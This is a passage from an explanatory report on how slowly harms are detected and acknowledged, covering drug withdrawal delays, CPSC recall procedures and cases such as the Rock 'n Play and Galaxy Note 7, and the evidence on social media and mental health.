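These medians cover only medicines that were eventually withdrawn, and the list probably favors harms that doctors can recognize. Case reports were the best evidence available for 71 percent of the withdrawals, and liver damage was the most common reason. The medians also measure only the time until the first country acted, so patients elsewhere often waited longer. *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs* (2015), by the same researchers, gives the example of the painkiller metamizole, which Norway and Sweden withdrew in 1974, 22 years after the first recorded death. Other countries took longer. Of 81 medicines launched after 1950 and withdrawn because of deaths, 38 were not withdrawn in any country until more than two years after the first reported death.

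Onakpoya and colleagues concluded that the delay between first report and withdrawal had not consistently shortened. Rawson (2016), in *Drug safety*, disagreed after grouping the same 462 medicines by launch date:

| Launch | Launch to first report | First report to withdrawal | Launch to withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1961 | 20 years | 16 years | 37 years |
| 1961–1975 | 8 years | 5 years | 17 years |
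| 1976–1990 | 3 years | 2 years | 6 years |
| 1991–2013 | 1 year | 1 year | 3 years |

The last row would show shorter delays even if drugs were not being withdrawn any faster. A medicine launched in 2005 could enter the list only if it was withdrawn by 2013, so its delay could not exceed eight years. *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* (2024) describes the same problem in studies of epidemics and calls it right truncation. Unlike censored drugs, which appear in the data with incomplete records, truncated drugs are missing from the data.

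The improvement between the two middle rows is more convincing. Regulators had at least 23 years to withdraw any medicine launched by 1990. Three-quarters of the withdrawals in the 1961–1975 group came within 22 years of launch. The median for that group would therefore still be at least ten years if withdrawals that took longer than 23 years were left out, compared with six for the next group.

### Why more actions can mean better detection

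*Era of faster FDA drug approval has also seen increased black-box warnings*, the extended study of 748 drugs published in 2014, compared drugs approved before and after a 1992 law intended to speed up FDA reviews. Over up to 16 years of follow-up, there were 21.2 new boxed warnings or withdrawals per 100 drugs approved before the law and 26.7 per 100 approved after it. Hurried reviews may have let through more dangerous drugs, or closer monitoring may have found more harms, but the researchers could not establish the cause.

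Some evidence from cancer drugs suggests that closer monitoring finds more harms. Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues (2026), in *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, studied 52 drugs that the FDA had approved before trials had confirmed their benefit. The FDA required further studies of all 52, and for 13 of them the studies had to include safety analyses. Twelve of those 13 later received a safety action, compared with 24 of the other 39. Mooghali and colleagues suggest that active monitoring helped reveal harms. The FDA may also have required safety analyses for drugs it was already worried about, which would produce the same pattern.

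Of these cancer drugs, 69 percent received an action, three times the share in Doernberg and colleagues' study. Much of the difference arises because Mooghali and colleagues also counted ordinary label warnings as actions. Only six of the 52 drugs received a new boxed warning. *Correlates of Labeling Changes and Serious Safety Outcomes for New Molecular Entities* (Pinnow, 2016) found that 73 percent of 278 drugs approved between 2002 and 2014 had some safety-related change or withdrawal, but only 13 percent had a serious one.

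Less testing before approval could also lead to more actions later. Bouwman and colleagues found that the median number of people who had taken a new medicine before European approval fell from about 1,900 in 2011 to generally below 900 from 2017 onward. However, medicines that later lost their authorization had not been tested in smaller trials than the rest.

The date of an action also depends on how regulators work. Lasser and colleagues found that the heart drug timolol received a boxed warning in 1983 about stopping treatment suddenly. Two similar drugs, metoprolol and atenolol, received the same warning in 1985 and 1987, and three others had none.

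### Approval date and mass use

Most of these studies measure time from approval because regulators publish that date, but wide use may come years later. Lexchin (2014), in *How safe are new drugs?*, found that 22 of 528 drugs approved in Canada from 1990 to 2009 later left the market, a median of 1,271 days (about three and a half years) after approval. The study counts one of them, the diabetes drug troglitazone, as having lasted 1,041 days, although a price dispute kept its maker from ever selling it in Canada. Lexchin notes that no public source gives the date each drug went on sale in Canada or the number of people who took it.

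Even when sales begin at once, some drugs have far more users than others. A drug with 500,000 users accumulates 30,000 person-years of use in about three weeks, while one with 2,000 users takes 15 years, so doctors would probably notice the same harm much sooner in the more widely used drug. In Doernberg and colleagues' study, drugs for rare diseases took about eight times as long to receive a first action as other drugs, although the confidence interval ran from 2.4 to 28.

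A drug can reach a great many people even if it is withdrawn quickly. Lasser and colleagues report that nearly 20 million Americans took at least one of five drugs withdrawn between September 1997 and September 1998, and three of the five had been on the market for less than two years.

The medians below therefore measure different waits, and none starts when a drug reached wide use.

| Population | Start | End | Median |
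|---|---|---|---|
| 548 US drugs approved 1975–1999; 56 with a change | Approval | New boxed warning or withdrawal | 7 years |
| The same 548 drugs; 16 withdrawn | Approval | Withdrawal | 2 years |
| 748 US drugs approved 1975–2009; 114 with a boxed warning | Approval | New boxed warning | 12 years |
| 528 Canadian drugs approved 1990–2009; 22 withdrawn | Approval | Withdrawal | 3.5 years |
| 222 US drugs approved 2001–2010; 71 with an action | Approval | First safety action | 4.2 years |
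| 164 US drugs approved from 2001 until the reform took effect; 34 with an action within five years | Approval | First safety action | 3.1 years |
| 396 US drugs approved from then until 2019; 57 with an action within five years | Approval | First safety action | 1.8 years |
| 52 US cancer drugs with accelerated approval, 2011–2020; 36 with an action | Approval | First safety action, including ordinary label warnings | 2.2 years |
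| Medicines launched after 1960 and withdrawn in at least one country | Launch | First reported reaction | 4 years |
| The same medicines | First reported reaction | First withdrawal | 3 years |
| The same medicines | Launch | First withdrawal | 10 years |

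## Consumer products: from first injury reports to recall

In the United States, a drug company needs a regulator's approval before it can sell a medicine, but a company can sell most household products without showing anyone that they are safe. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) sets mandatory standards for some products, while others have only voluntary standards or none. Hazards are therefore often discovered only after a product is on sale, and the speed of the response depends on who hears about the injuries and what they can do with the information.

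### How an injury report becomes a recall

According to Justia's *Injury and Accident Law*, companies often learn of problems long before the CPSC does because customers complain to them directly. Section 15(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act requires manufacturers, importers, distributors and retailers to tell the CPSC about any defect that could create a substantial risk of injury, any unreasonable risk of serious injury or death, and any breach of a safety rule. They must report within 24 hours of obtaining reportable information, according to the CPSC's *Duty To Report Questions*. A company that is unsure whether information is reportable may first investigate for a reasonable time, normally up to ten working days.

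The CPSC can fine companies that report late, but the duty to report leaves much to their judgment. A company that decides its product had nothing to do with a death may conclude that it does not have to report the death.

The commission also collects death certificates, takes complaints from the public through a website, and records product injuries treated in the emergency departments of about 100 hospitals. The hospital sample works well for common injuries, such as falls from ladders. But it covers only about one in fifty American emergency departments, so if 30 babies died in a product over ten years, the sample would more likely than not miss all of them.

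Section 6(b) of the same act limits what the commission can tell the public. According to the CPSC's *Information Disclosure Under Section 6(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act* (2023), before releasing information that would let the public identify a product's maker, the commission must notify the company and normally give it 15 days to comment. It must also take reasonable steps to ensure that the information is accurate and fair. The company can sue to block the release. Reports that companies file under section 15(b) have stronger protection. The commission can release them only if it has sued the company, accepted its plan for fixing the problem, obtained its consent, or published a finding that public health and safety require disclosure.

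The law firm Mintz (2020) defends these rules, arguing that companies report more readily if they need not fear inaccurate publicity. Public Citizen's *Delay and Secrecy* (2019) objects that the rules delay warnings to consumers. Both effects are plausible, but other agencies manage without such a rule. David Friedman, a former head of the US road-safety regulator, called section 6(b) "a dangerous anomaly among federal safety agencies." He said his agency could press for the recall of millions of Takata airbags because it was free to share what it knew.

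Most recalls are agreements between the commission and a company. In fiscal 2024 the commission negotiated 333 of them, covering 41 million products, according to a National Consumers League (2026) letter to the Senate. If a company refuses, the commission can bring an administrative case, the outcome of which the company can appeal, or ask a federal court to act against an imminent hazard. Neither process is quick. The commission also offers a "fast-track" procedure, in which a company that promptly stops sales and starts a recall avoids a formal staff finding that its product is hazardous. This gets products off the shelves sooner, but a recall can go ahead without anyone formally concluding that the product hurt people.

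### The Rock 'n Play goes on sale

Linda Chapman, an industrial designer at Fisher-Price, proposed the Rock 'n Play in 2008. Her son had slept badly as a baby, and his pediatrician had suggested raising his head. American pediatricians already recommended that babies sleep on their backs on a firm crib mattress. A 2006 study had warned that babies could have dangerous breathing problems when they slept in car seats, which are slightly steeper than the Rock 'n Play's thirty degrees.

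The House Committee on Oversight and Reform found that Fisher-Price's own safety committee had asked three times, between August 2008 and February 2009, for research on how babies would lie in the sleeper. The company did no research showing that the sleeper's angle was safe. Kitty Pilarz, who chaired the safety committee, told congressional staff that such research was unlikely to exist because "people research things that are not safe." But with a new kind of product, there may be no research showing danger because nobody has studied it yet.

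Fisher-Price consulted one doctor, a family physician named Gary Deegear. He told the company pediatricians recommended a thirty-degree angle for babies with reflux, or even sleeping in a car seat for months. When an employee asked what would happen if a small baby slid down and became "scrunched-up," Deegear answered that babies spend their whole time in the womb that way. Pilarz thought this answer was unusual, but the company did not check it with a pediatrician. She had phoned her own pediatricians about the product and did not think they had called back. She defended the company by saying that it did not normally consult doctors about new products and that its home test of 62 babies was larger than usual.

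The CPSC had an early chance to stop the design in 2010, when it proposed limiting infant sleep products to an angle of five degrees. Fisher-Price objected that this would ban products that did not pose the risk in question, and the commission left inclined sleepers out of the rule. It referred them to ASTM International, a private organization that publishes voluntary standards. A Fisher-Price engineer led the ASTM committee, which in May 2015 set a limit of thirty degrees, the same angle as the Rock 'n Play. In early discussions, the committee had started from the 45-degree limit for car seats and subtracted a safety margin.

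Authorities abroad were less accommodating. Fisher-Price kept selling the sleeper in Australia for another year after the regulator's email of June 2010. Canada's health ministry told the company to market it as a "soother" instead of a "sleeper." Fisher-Price surveyed 327 expectant mothers, found them less interested in buying a soother, and stopped selling the product in Canada in July 2011. In Britain, the Royal College of Midwives advised that babies should spend no more than two hours a day in it and should not use it as a cot. Congressional staff found no sign that any of these objections led Fisher-Price to review the product's safety again.

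### From the first injury reports to the recall

In October 2012, a mother told Fisher-Price that her son had stopped breathing in the sleeper a year earlier, when he was two months old. She thought the slope had pushed his head onto his chest, and he recovered when she picked him up. Six weeks later, the company received its first report of a death, which had happened in September 2011. If both families had reported immediately, Fisher-Price would have known of both cases about two years after release. The company gave the mother a refund and closed the second case after its email and phone call went unanswered. In February 2013, the pediatrician Roy Benaroch wrote to the company that the product was unsafe for routine sleep. Fisher-Price replied that it complied with all applicable standards and that worried parents should talk to their pediatricians.

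The CPSC had reports of 15 deaths when it first raised concerns with Fisher-Price in February 2018. The company confirmed 14 and listed eight more babies who had stopped breathing or shown distress. When a senior CPSC official learned that the commission's count had risen to 17, she wrote to a colleague, "Holy cow! We need to discuss this." In May 2018 the commission warned parents, without naming Fisher-Price or the Rock 'n Play, that babies had died in inclined sleepers and urged them to use the restraints.

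The commission also hired Erin Mannen, a biomechanics researcher at the University of Arkansas for Medical Sciences, to find out whether babies on an incline were more likely to roll over and suffocate. Her study cost $248,000, less than 1 percent of what Fisher-Price earned from the sleeper in 2017.

The public learned the product's name because of a clerical error. In early 2019, the commission answered a data request from Consumer Reports, a nonprofit magazine that tests products, without removing manufacturers' names. The magazine's reporters found at least 29 deaths linked to the Rock 'n Play and asked the commission for comment on April 1, 2019. The commission says in its *Section 6(b) Information Disclosure* that it discovered the error that day and immediately stopped sending out such data. It asked the magazine to destroy the data it had received, but the magazine refused.

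Also on April 1, the commission told Fisher-Price that it would issue a warning about the sleeper and gave the company 24 hours to comment. On April 4, Fisher-Price offered to stop sales and send new warning labels to owners, but the commission wanted owners to have the option of a refund. The commission's public warning on April 5 told parents only to stop using the product once a baby was three months old or could roll over, and mentioned ten deaths since 2015. On April 12, the commission and Fisher-Price announced the recall of all 4.7 million sleepers.

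Congressional staff concluded that neither side had been planning a recall before Consumer Reports called, and that the sleeper might otherwise still have been on sale in 2021. The first conclusion fits the dates, but the second is doubtful. Mannen's preliminary findings were already worrying officials in April 2019, and in September her team reported that none of the inclined sleepers it had tested was safe for infant sleep. Without the leak, that final report would probably have forced a decision five months later.

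The staff also blamed section 6(b) for the public's ignorance, with some justification, because the law made naming the product slow and risky. But the law also let the commission shorten the comment period and publish a finding that public health required disclosure. The commission cut the period to one day in April 2019, so it could have tried to do so a year earlier, when it already knew of 17 deaths. It was also reluctant to act before it had stronger evidence.

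### Deaths in the sleeper and deaths caused by it

| Date | Deaths | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| February 2018 | 14 | Deaths that Fisher-Price confirmed had involved the product |
| February 2018 | 17 | Deaths in the CPSC's own case file |
| April 5, 2019 | 10 | Babies three months or older who had rolled over, since 2015 |
| April 2019 | At least 29 | Deaths that Consumer Reports found in the CPSC's data |
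| April 12, 2019 | Over 30 | Deaths in the recall announcement |
| June 2021 | More than 50 | Deaths over the product's ten years on the market, according to congressional staff |

These figures may include deaths that the sleeper did not cause, because babies also die in cribs. About 3,500 American babies a year, or one in every 1,100 born, die suddenly and unexpectedly, most of them while asleep. Suppose that each of the 4.7 million sleepers held one baby, who faced a tenth of that risk while in it. About 430 babies would then have died in a Rock 'n Play even if it were as safe as a crib. The one-tenth is a guess, but a much smaller share would still give more deaths than anyone had recorded. This does not show that the sleeper was safe, because the known cases were probably only some of the total. Families and doctors had no particular reason to report the product after an unexplained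 death.

The better evidence comes from how the babies died. Some had rolled from their backs onto their stomachs. Mannen's team found that babies lying face-down in an inclined sleeper had to work their abdominal muscles much harder than on a flat surface, so they would tire sooner, and measurements of their blood oxygen indicated a higher risk of suffocation. The team also found some evidence that the slope made rolling over easier. These results make it likely that the sleeper contributed to the deaths of babies who rolled over. They are less informative about babies who were found on their backs and whose autopsies revealed no cause.

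Fisher-Price and its parent company, Mattel, denied that the sleeper had caused any of the deaths. They attributed some to loose bedding, existing illnesses or babies rolling over, and considered the rest too poorly documented to blame the product. In December 2017, for example, a baby died after his parents reportedly strapped him in on his back and later found him face-down. Pilarz said the police thought the baby might not have been wearing the restraint. Any single death may well have had another explanation, but that would be true even if the sleeper was dangerous, so a company that waits for a death with no other possible cause may wait a very long time. Healthy babies normally learn to roll over, so a product for sleeping babies needs to be safe when they do.

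Mattel's best argument is that the Consumer Product Safety Commission had accepted the design. In April 2017, two years before the recall, the commission proposed making the thirty-degree industry standard mandatory. Mattel still defended the sleeper when the House Committee on Oversight and Reform called its chief executive, Ynon Kreiz, to the hearing announced in the committee's *Sleeping Danger* (2021). During the recall negotiations, Fisher-Price had also wanted the agreement to emphasize that the commission had not found a substantial hazard, but the commission refused.

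### The Samsung Galaxy Note 7

Samsung released the Galaxy Note 7, a smartphone, on August 19, 2016. On August 24, a report of a burned phone appeared online in South Korea. Samsung said it knew of 35 cases worldwide by September 1, and the next day it stopped sales and offered to replace about 2.5 million phones. The U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) announced a recall of about one million phones in the United States on September 15. By then, American owners had reported 92 overheating batteries, 26 of which had burned someone.

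The batteries came from two suppliers, and Samsung believed that only one supplier's were faulty, so it fitted the replacement phones with batteries from the other. In early October, several of these phones also caught fire, including one on a passenger plane still at the gate in Louisville, Kentucky. Samsung ended production on October 11. On October 13, 55 days after the phone's release, the CPSC extended the recall to all of the roughly 1.9 million phones sold in the United States. Samsung had sold about three million worldwide.

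In January 2017, Samsung announced that it had found the cause of the Galaxy Note 7 fires after testing more than 200,000 phones and 30,000 separate batteries. The first supplier's battery had too little room in its casing, which bent an electrode at one corner. In the second supplier's battery, sharp points left over from welding could pierce the insulation. Either fault could cause a short circuit and start a fire. Samsung had admitted the danger within two weeks of the phone's release, but its first explanation was incomplete, and the replacement phones it issued on that basis also had faulty batteries.

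Fires in Samsung's Galaxy Note 7 were rare enough that ordinary testing could miss them. In the first four weeks after release, about one in 11,000 of the phones in the United States overheated. If Samsung had given the phone to 10,000 people for a month before release, there would still have been a 40 percent chance that no phone overheated.

### Why the phone took weeks and the sleeper took years

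Phones hardly ever burst into flames, so a single burned phone was enough to make people suspect the battery. The unusual blood clots that doctors noticed after the AstraZeneca vaccine were also very rare otherwise. But a baby who dies in its sleep in a Rock 'n Play looks much like one who dies in a crib, and the official cause of the first death reported to Fisher-Price was sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS). Every such death could be given an ordinary explanation, as could every heart attack among Vioxx users.

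Engineers could also examine the phone's failure directly, by taking apart burned batteries and charging thousands of new ones until some failed. Nobody could run similar tests on babies, so Mannen's team had to rely on muscle activity and blood oxygen. The consulting firm Exponent worked on both products. It studied the batteries themselves for Samsung, but had little more than sales figures and death reports for Fisher-Price's comparison of its product with cribs.

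Phone owners posted pictures of the fire damage, and reporters kept a running count that Samsung could not control. Samsung should not get too much credit for honesty, since the fires were already in the news and it had little opportunity to deny them. The infant deaths were reported to Fisher-Price and the CPSC one at a time, and the families did not know about each other. Consumer Reports found the pattern because it accidentally received the reports and was free to publish what it found, not because it had expertise that the commission lacked.

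An American recall took even longer. On July 21, 2025, the CPSC and three manufacturers, Bestway, Intex and Polygroup, recalled about five million above-ground swimming pools. A strap ran around the outside of the pools' legs, and small children could use it as a foothold to climb in. The commission believed that nine children aged between 22 months and three years had drowned this way, the first in 2007 and the last in 2022. The remedy was a free replacement rope that did not provide a foothold.

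The recall came about 18 years after the first of those deaths and three years after the last. The announcement gave the dates of the deaths but not when the companies or the commission learned of them, so the acknowledgement lag may have been much shorter than 18 years. But the circumstances closely resemble those of the Rock 'n Play. When a toddler drowns in a backyard pool, people tend to assume an adult looked away, and a strap attracts little attention. The nine deaths occurred over 15 years in pools from three manufacturers, so each company may have known of only a few.

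| | Galaxy Note 7 | Rock 'n Play | Above-ground pools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | August 19, 2016 | October 2009 | 2002 |
| First signal | Burned phone, August 24, 2016 | Australian email, June 2010, or death report, December 2012 | First known death, 2007 |
| Acknowledgement | First recall, September 2, 2016 | Recall, April 2019 | Recall, July 2025 |
| Detection lag | 5 days | 8 months, or 3 years 2 months | About 5 years |
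| Acknowledgement lag | 9 days | 8 years 10 months, or 6 years 4 months | Up to about 18 years |

### The regulator in 2026

The CPSC has recently lost both staff and leadership. President Trump fired its three Democratic commissioners in May 2025. A judge reinstated them, but an appeals court upheld the firings in September 2026, and Bicycle Retailer and Industry News' *Fired CPSC commissioners' case officially closed by judge* (2026) reports that the judge closed the case on November 30. Another commissioner resigned in the late summer of 2025, leaving Acting Chairman Peter Feldman as the only commissioner for about a year. According to Mondaq's *CPSC Notification Requirements, Recalls and Recent Enforcement Actions*, the two had voted before that resignation to delegate nearly all of the commission's authority to Feldman, and no court had ruled on whether this was legal. Two new commissioners,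 announced in the CPSC's *U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission Welcomes Commissioners Sessions and Lorenze* (2026), had joined by September 8, 2026, restoring the quorum.

In 2025 the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) asked Congress to cut its staff from 534 to 459. Its latest request would keep the staff at 459 and reduce the budget to $135 million, according to Product Safety Letter's *CPSC Budget Request Is for Reduction to $135 Million* (2026).

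The commission also withdrew four proposed safety rules in August 2025. One would have banned certain aerosol dusters, whose propellant some people inhale. The National Consumers League notes that the commission had counted more than 1,000 deaths from inhaling such products between 2012 and 2021. Another of the rules, on off-road vehicles that roll over, had been pending since 2014. Former commissioner Richard Trumka says in CBS News' *A mom pushed for a toy regulation after her baby died* that more than a dozen other proposals have stalled. The commission replied that it judges itself by how many unsafe products it keeps away from consumers, not by how many rules it makes.

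Consumer Reports' *The Tiny Government Agency That Protects Americans From Dangerous Products Is Broken* (2026) reports that former staff members of the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) fear the agency is weaker than ever. Feldman calls its enforcement results unprecedented. A high number of recalls would not resolve this disagreement, because it does not show how long each hazard had been on the market. The agency's independent inspector general has praised its new managers for tackling old problems. Their projects include a center for data analysis, but the CPSC Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) notes that auditors have not yet examined such changes.

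According to Mondaq's *CPSC Releases Fiscal Year 2026 Operating Plan*, the commission also plans to expand its hospital injury system and use AI to sort health records and incident reports, so that it can monitor injuries across the whole population as they happen. That could reveal a cluster of rare deaths that 100 hospitals would miss, if the records identify the product. The commission would still have to notify the manufacturer before naming it and, in most cases, negotiate the recall.

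## Social media: measuring a common and gradual harm

Researchers most often suspect social media of gradually worsening mood and anxiety, especially in adolescents. The suspicion arose because young people's mental health got worse as the platforms spread. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, note that the number of Americans aged 18 to 23 who reported a major depressive episode in the past year rose by 83 percent between 2008 and 2018. Researchers disagree about how much of that rise, if any, social media caused.

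### Why the cause is hard to isolate

Depression has a high background rate among young people. Braghieri and colleagues put it at 25 percent for college students, so when a student becomes depressed after joining Instagram, people are no more likely to suspect Instagram than they were to suspect Vioxx when a user had a heart attack.

Comparing users with nonusers is little help in measuring the harm of social media because there are so few nonusers. In *World Happiness Report 2026* (Helliwell, Layard and colleagues, 2026), Jonathan Haidt and Zach Rausch, two leading critics of social media, assume that 90 percent of American adolescents use at least one platform. The rest are probably unusual. In survey data from 47 countries, girls who used social media for less than an hour a day were more satisfied with their lives, on average, than girls who used none. A little social media may be good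 for girls, or those who abstain may differ in some other way, such as having fewer friends to talk to online.

People also choose how much time to spend on the platforms, which leads to confounding. A breakup, for example, may make someone feel worse and also give them more free evenings for Instagram.

Social media may affect people who don't use it. A girl who never joins Snapchat may miss out if her friends make their weekend plans there. In *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, Felton (2026) describes other ways the effects could spread: friends may show her posts, their distress may affect her mood, and schools may come to assume that everyone is online. A comparison of users and nonusers in the same class would miss any harm that reached both groups.

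Social media platforms have detailed records of what people look at and for how long, but outside researchers can rarely use them. Most surveys rely instead on people's estimates of their own daily hours.

### What an effect size means

Mood has no natural unit, so researchers express effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores spread around the average. On a well-being scale with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, about two-thirds of people score between 40 and 60. An effect of 0.06 standard deviations is 0.6 points on this scale, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to just above the 52nd.

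An average effect of that size could reflect very different effects on individual users. If a product lowers everyone's mood by 0.06 standard deviations, hardly anyone will notice. If it lowers the mood of one user in ten by 0.6 and does nothing to the other nine, the average is the same, but those affected are much worse off. Benefits to some people can also cancel out harms to others in the average. In the 47-country data, the heaviest users were more likely than light users to report complete satisfaction with their lives, and also more likely to report very low satisfaction. This pattern was clearest among boys.

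A small shift also has a larger proportional effect at the extremes. Suppose depression scores follow a bell curve and 5 percent of adolescents score badly enough to count as severely depressed. If everyone's score worsens by 0.1 standard deviations, the share past the threshold rises to about 6.1 percent, an increase of more than a fifth. Haidt and Rausch estimate that the United States has 39 million adolescent users, so this would mean over 400,000 more cases among them.

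### Surveys of use and mood

Most of the evidence comes from surveys that ask people how much they use social media and how they feel. Haidt and Rausch rely partly on a British survey of 10,904 children aged 14. Those who spent five or more hours a day on social media were about twice as likely to have symptoms of depression as those who spent less than one hour. For girls the ratio was 2.65, similar to the ratio for sleeping less than seven hours a night.

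Other researchers find much weaker links. In 2022, Jeff Hancock and colleagues combined 226 studies and found a correlation of 0.01 between social media use and a broad measure of well-being, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was 0.13 for depression and 0.18 for anxiety. Social media use therefore accounts for less than 2 percent of the variation in depression (the square of 0.13).

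A doubled risk of depression and a correlation of 0.13 between social media use and depression can describe the same population. Suppose heavy users are 1.4 standard deviations above average in their use and light users are 1.4 below. With a correlation of 0.13, the heavy users would score about 0.36 standard deviations worse for depression. If 10 percent of the light users are depressed, about 18 percent of the heavy users would be, which is nearly double. People who think the link is large and people who think it is small can therefore both quote accurate numbers.

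Researchers also disagree about what to measure. Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski concluded in 2019 that the association between digital technology and adolescent well-being was too small to justify new policies. Jean Twenge, Haidt and others reanalyzed their data, looking only at social media and at symptoms of anxiety and depression. The association grew to about 0.20 standard deviations for girls but was only 0.04 for boys. The narrower measure fits the hypothesis better, since the original one included items such as whether a child shares toys. However, analysts who can divide the data in many ways will often find one that makes the association larger.

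Following the same people over time can show whether heavy use or low mood came first. In a study of 6,595 Americans aged 12 to 15, heavy use predicted later symptoms of anxiety and depression. The psychologist Candice Odgers argues that the research instead suggests that troubled adolescents turn to the platforms. Haidt and Rausch reply that the three studies Odgers cites do not show this, and that one of them found effects in both directions among girls. They also acknowledge a new study by Cheng and colleagues in which social media use did not predict later symptoms in either sex.

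Even if surveys clearly showed that social media use came before the harm, something else could have caused both. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) applied the usual survey methods to people who were also taking part in a randomized experiment. The survey results differed from the experimental results in unpredictable directions, so readers cannot correct survey results simply by assuming that they exaggerate the effect.

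### Facebook's arrival at American colleges

Between February 2004 and September 2006, Facebook opened to colleges in stages and admitted only people with a college email address. Braghieri and colleagues matched the opening dates at 775 colleges with more than 430,000 responses to a student health survey that ran from 2000 to 2008. The survey had no questions about Facebook, but about 85 percent of students at colleges with access had a profile by September 2005, so the researchers could compare whole student bodies. This avoids the problem of individuals choosing whether to join and captures effects that spread among friends.

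The method, called difference-in-differences, compares how outcomes change over time at different colleges. Suppose the share of depressed students rises from 25 to 28 percent at a college that has just received Facebook, and from 22 to 23 percent at one that does not have it yet. The estimated effect is 3 − 1 = 2 percentage points. This calculation removes permanent differences between the colleges and the effects of national events that affect both equally.

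After Facebook arrived, an index of poor mental health rose by 0.085 standard deviations. Braghieri and colleagues equate this to a rise in depression from 25 to 27 percent, and to about 22 percent of the effect of losing a job on mental health. The effect was larger among students who lived off campus or did not belong to fraternities and sororities, perhaps because Facebook showed them social events they were missing. Under assumptions the researchers call relatively strong, Facebook accounts for about 24 percent of the increase in severe depression among college students over two decades. That figure is speculative because the study measured the effect over at most two and a half years.

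Even the main result depends on comparing very different students. Harvard and other selective universities received Facebook first, while community colleges were among the last. Eckles (2023), in *thefacebook and mental health trends*, points out that students in the first group already had worse mental health than those in the last, and that this gap was about as large as the estimated effect. The method assumes that, without Facebook, mental health would have changed by the same amount in both groups. Leaving out the first group lowers the estimate to 0.059, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about −0.02 to 0.14. Leaving out the last group also makes the result statistically insignificant.

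Braghieri and colleagues replied that the first group had used Facebook longest and may have included more vulnerable students, so omitting it could understate the average effect. Eckles, who once worked for Facebook, accepts this but doubts that the comparison is valid. The study is still better evidence than most surveys. It is also limited by its age, because Facebook in 2005 had no news feed and students used it on computers, not phones.

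Several studies use the spread of fast internet in a similar way. Haidt and Rausch cite research from Germany, Italy, Spain and the United States that found worse mental health after broadband arrived, mostly among young people and especially young women. Another American study, covering 2000 to 2008, found improvements and attributed them to stronger local economies. Broadband also brings games and streaming video, so none of these studies can isolate the effect of social media.

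### Paying people to quit

Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, paid randomly chosen Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm election. Because chance decided who was paid to leave, users' own choices cannot explain the results. These users reported greater well-being than a comparison group, spent more time with family and friends and more time watching television alone, and knew less about the news.

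The 2025 study by Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues was much larger. The researchers worked with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, before the 2020 presidential election. They offered a randomly chosen 27 percent of participants $150 to stay off one platform for six weeks, and the rest $25 to stay off it for the first week only. The comparison therefore measures the effect of five extra weeks off the platform. Meta's records showed who had stayed off, and the academics' agreement with the company gave them the final say over the analysis and text.

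| | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 19,857 | 15,585 |
| Improvement in combined index (standard deviations) | 0.060 | 0.041 |
| Improvement in happiness | 0.064 | 0.044 |
| Improvement in depression | 0.039 | 0.026 |
| Improvement in anxiety | 0.028 | 0.024 |
| Change in total time on phone apps | 9 minutes a day less | No clear change |

The improvement in the Facebook index is unlikely to be due to chance. The Instagram result was weaker and fell short of the study's threshold for statistical significance after the researchers adjusted for testing 61 outcomes. The average effect across both platforms and all three emotions is equivalent to 3.8 percent of people saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes." Psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioral therapy improve well-being several times as much, by about 0.27 standard deviations on average.

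Women aged 18 to 24 improved by 0.111 standard deviations when they left Instagram, more than any other group of its users. This fits the common concern about young women, but the researchers had not planned the comparison, and the difference between the groups could be due to chance (P = 0.06).

This is the most precise evidence available, but its scope is narrow. People who left Instagram spent the time on other apps, so the experiment compares Instagram with apps such as TikTok and YouTube and provides little evidence about the effects of spending that time offline. All the participants were adults, and fewer than 1 percent of the users Meta invited took part. The study also excluded anyone who would not give up the platform for $25 a week, which may have ruled out the most dependent users. Participants knew whether they had quit, and some may have reported feeling better because they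 expected to.

### Combining smaller experiments

Most other experiments were too small to detect such effects. As a rule of thumb, a trial needs about 16/d² people per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations. That is about 4,400 people per group for an effect of 0.06. *The effects of social media restriction* (Burnell et al., 2025) combined 32 trials with a total of 5,544 participants, an average of 173 per trial. A trial of that size can reliably detect only effects of about 0.43 or more, although measuring people's mood beforehand lets it detect somewhat smaller ones.

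Pooled results from the trials also conflict. After removing problematic cases, Burnell and colleagues found that cutting back on social media reduced depression by 0.19 standard deviations and anxiety by 0.28, and increased well-being by 0.22. *The effects of social media abstinence on affective well-being and life satisfaction* (Lemahieu and colleagues, 2025) found no significant effect on positive mood, negative mood or life satisfaction. An earlier analysis of 27 studies by the psychologist Chris Ferguson found an average improvement of 0.088, with a confidence interval from −0.018 to 0.197. Ferguson concluded that the experiments undermined the claim that using less social media would improve adolescents' mental health.

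Part of the disagreement is about how long people need to stay off social media. *Fundamental Flaws in Meta-Analytical Review of Social Media Experiments*, a critique of Ferguson's analysis, groups the same studies by the length of the break. Well-being worsened by 0.18 standard deviations in one-day breaks, hardly changed in one-week breaks and improved by 0.20 in longer ones. Haidt and Rausch attribute the early worsening to withdrawal. That is plausible, but critics grouped the studies this way after Ferguson's results were known, and the longer trials may have differed in other ways.

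The Meta experiment's breaks lasted six weeks, so withdrawal cannot explain its small effects. Its improvements in depression, 0.039 and 0.026, were about a fifth or less of Burnell and colleagues' pooled average. Journals may be less likely to publish small trials with disappointing results, which would make that average too high. But the Meta experiment measured each emotion with a single question, and imprecise measurement makes a standardized effect smaller. The true effect of a few weeks' break for adults is probably between the two estimates.

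More recent trials have not settled the question. ConsumerAffairs' *Social media limits may not be the wellness fix young adults need* (2026) describes several attempts to replicate a promising 2018 trial. Most young adults struggled to keep to the limits on their social media use, and those who did cut back reported no greater improvement than people who used it as usual.

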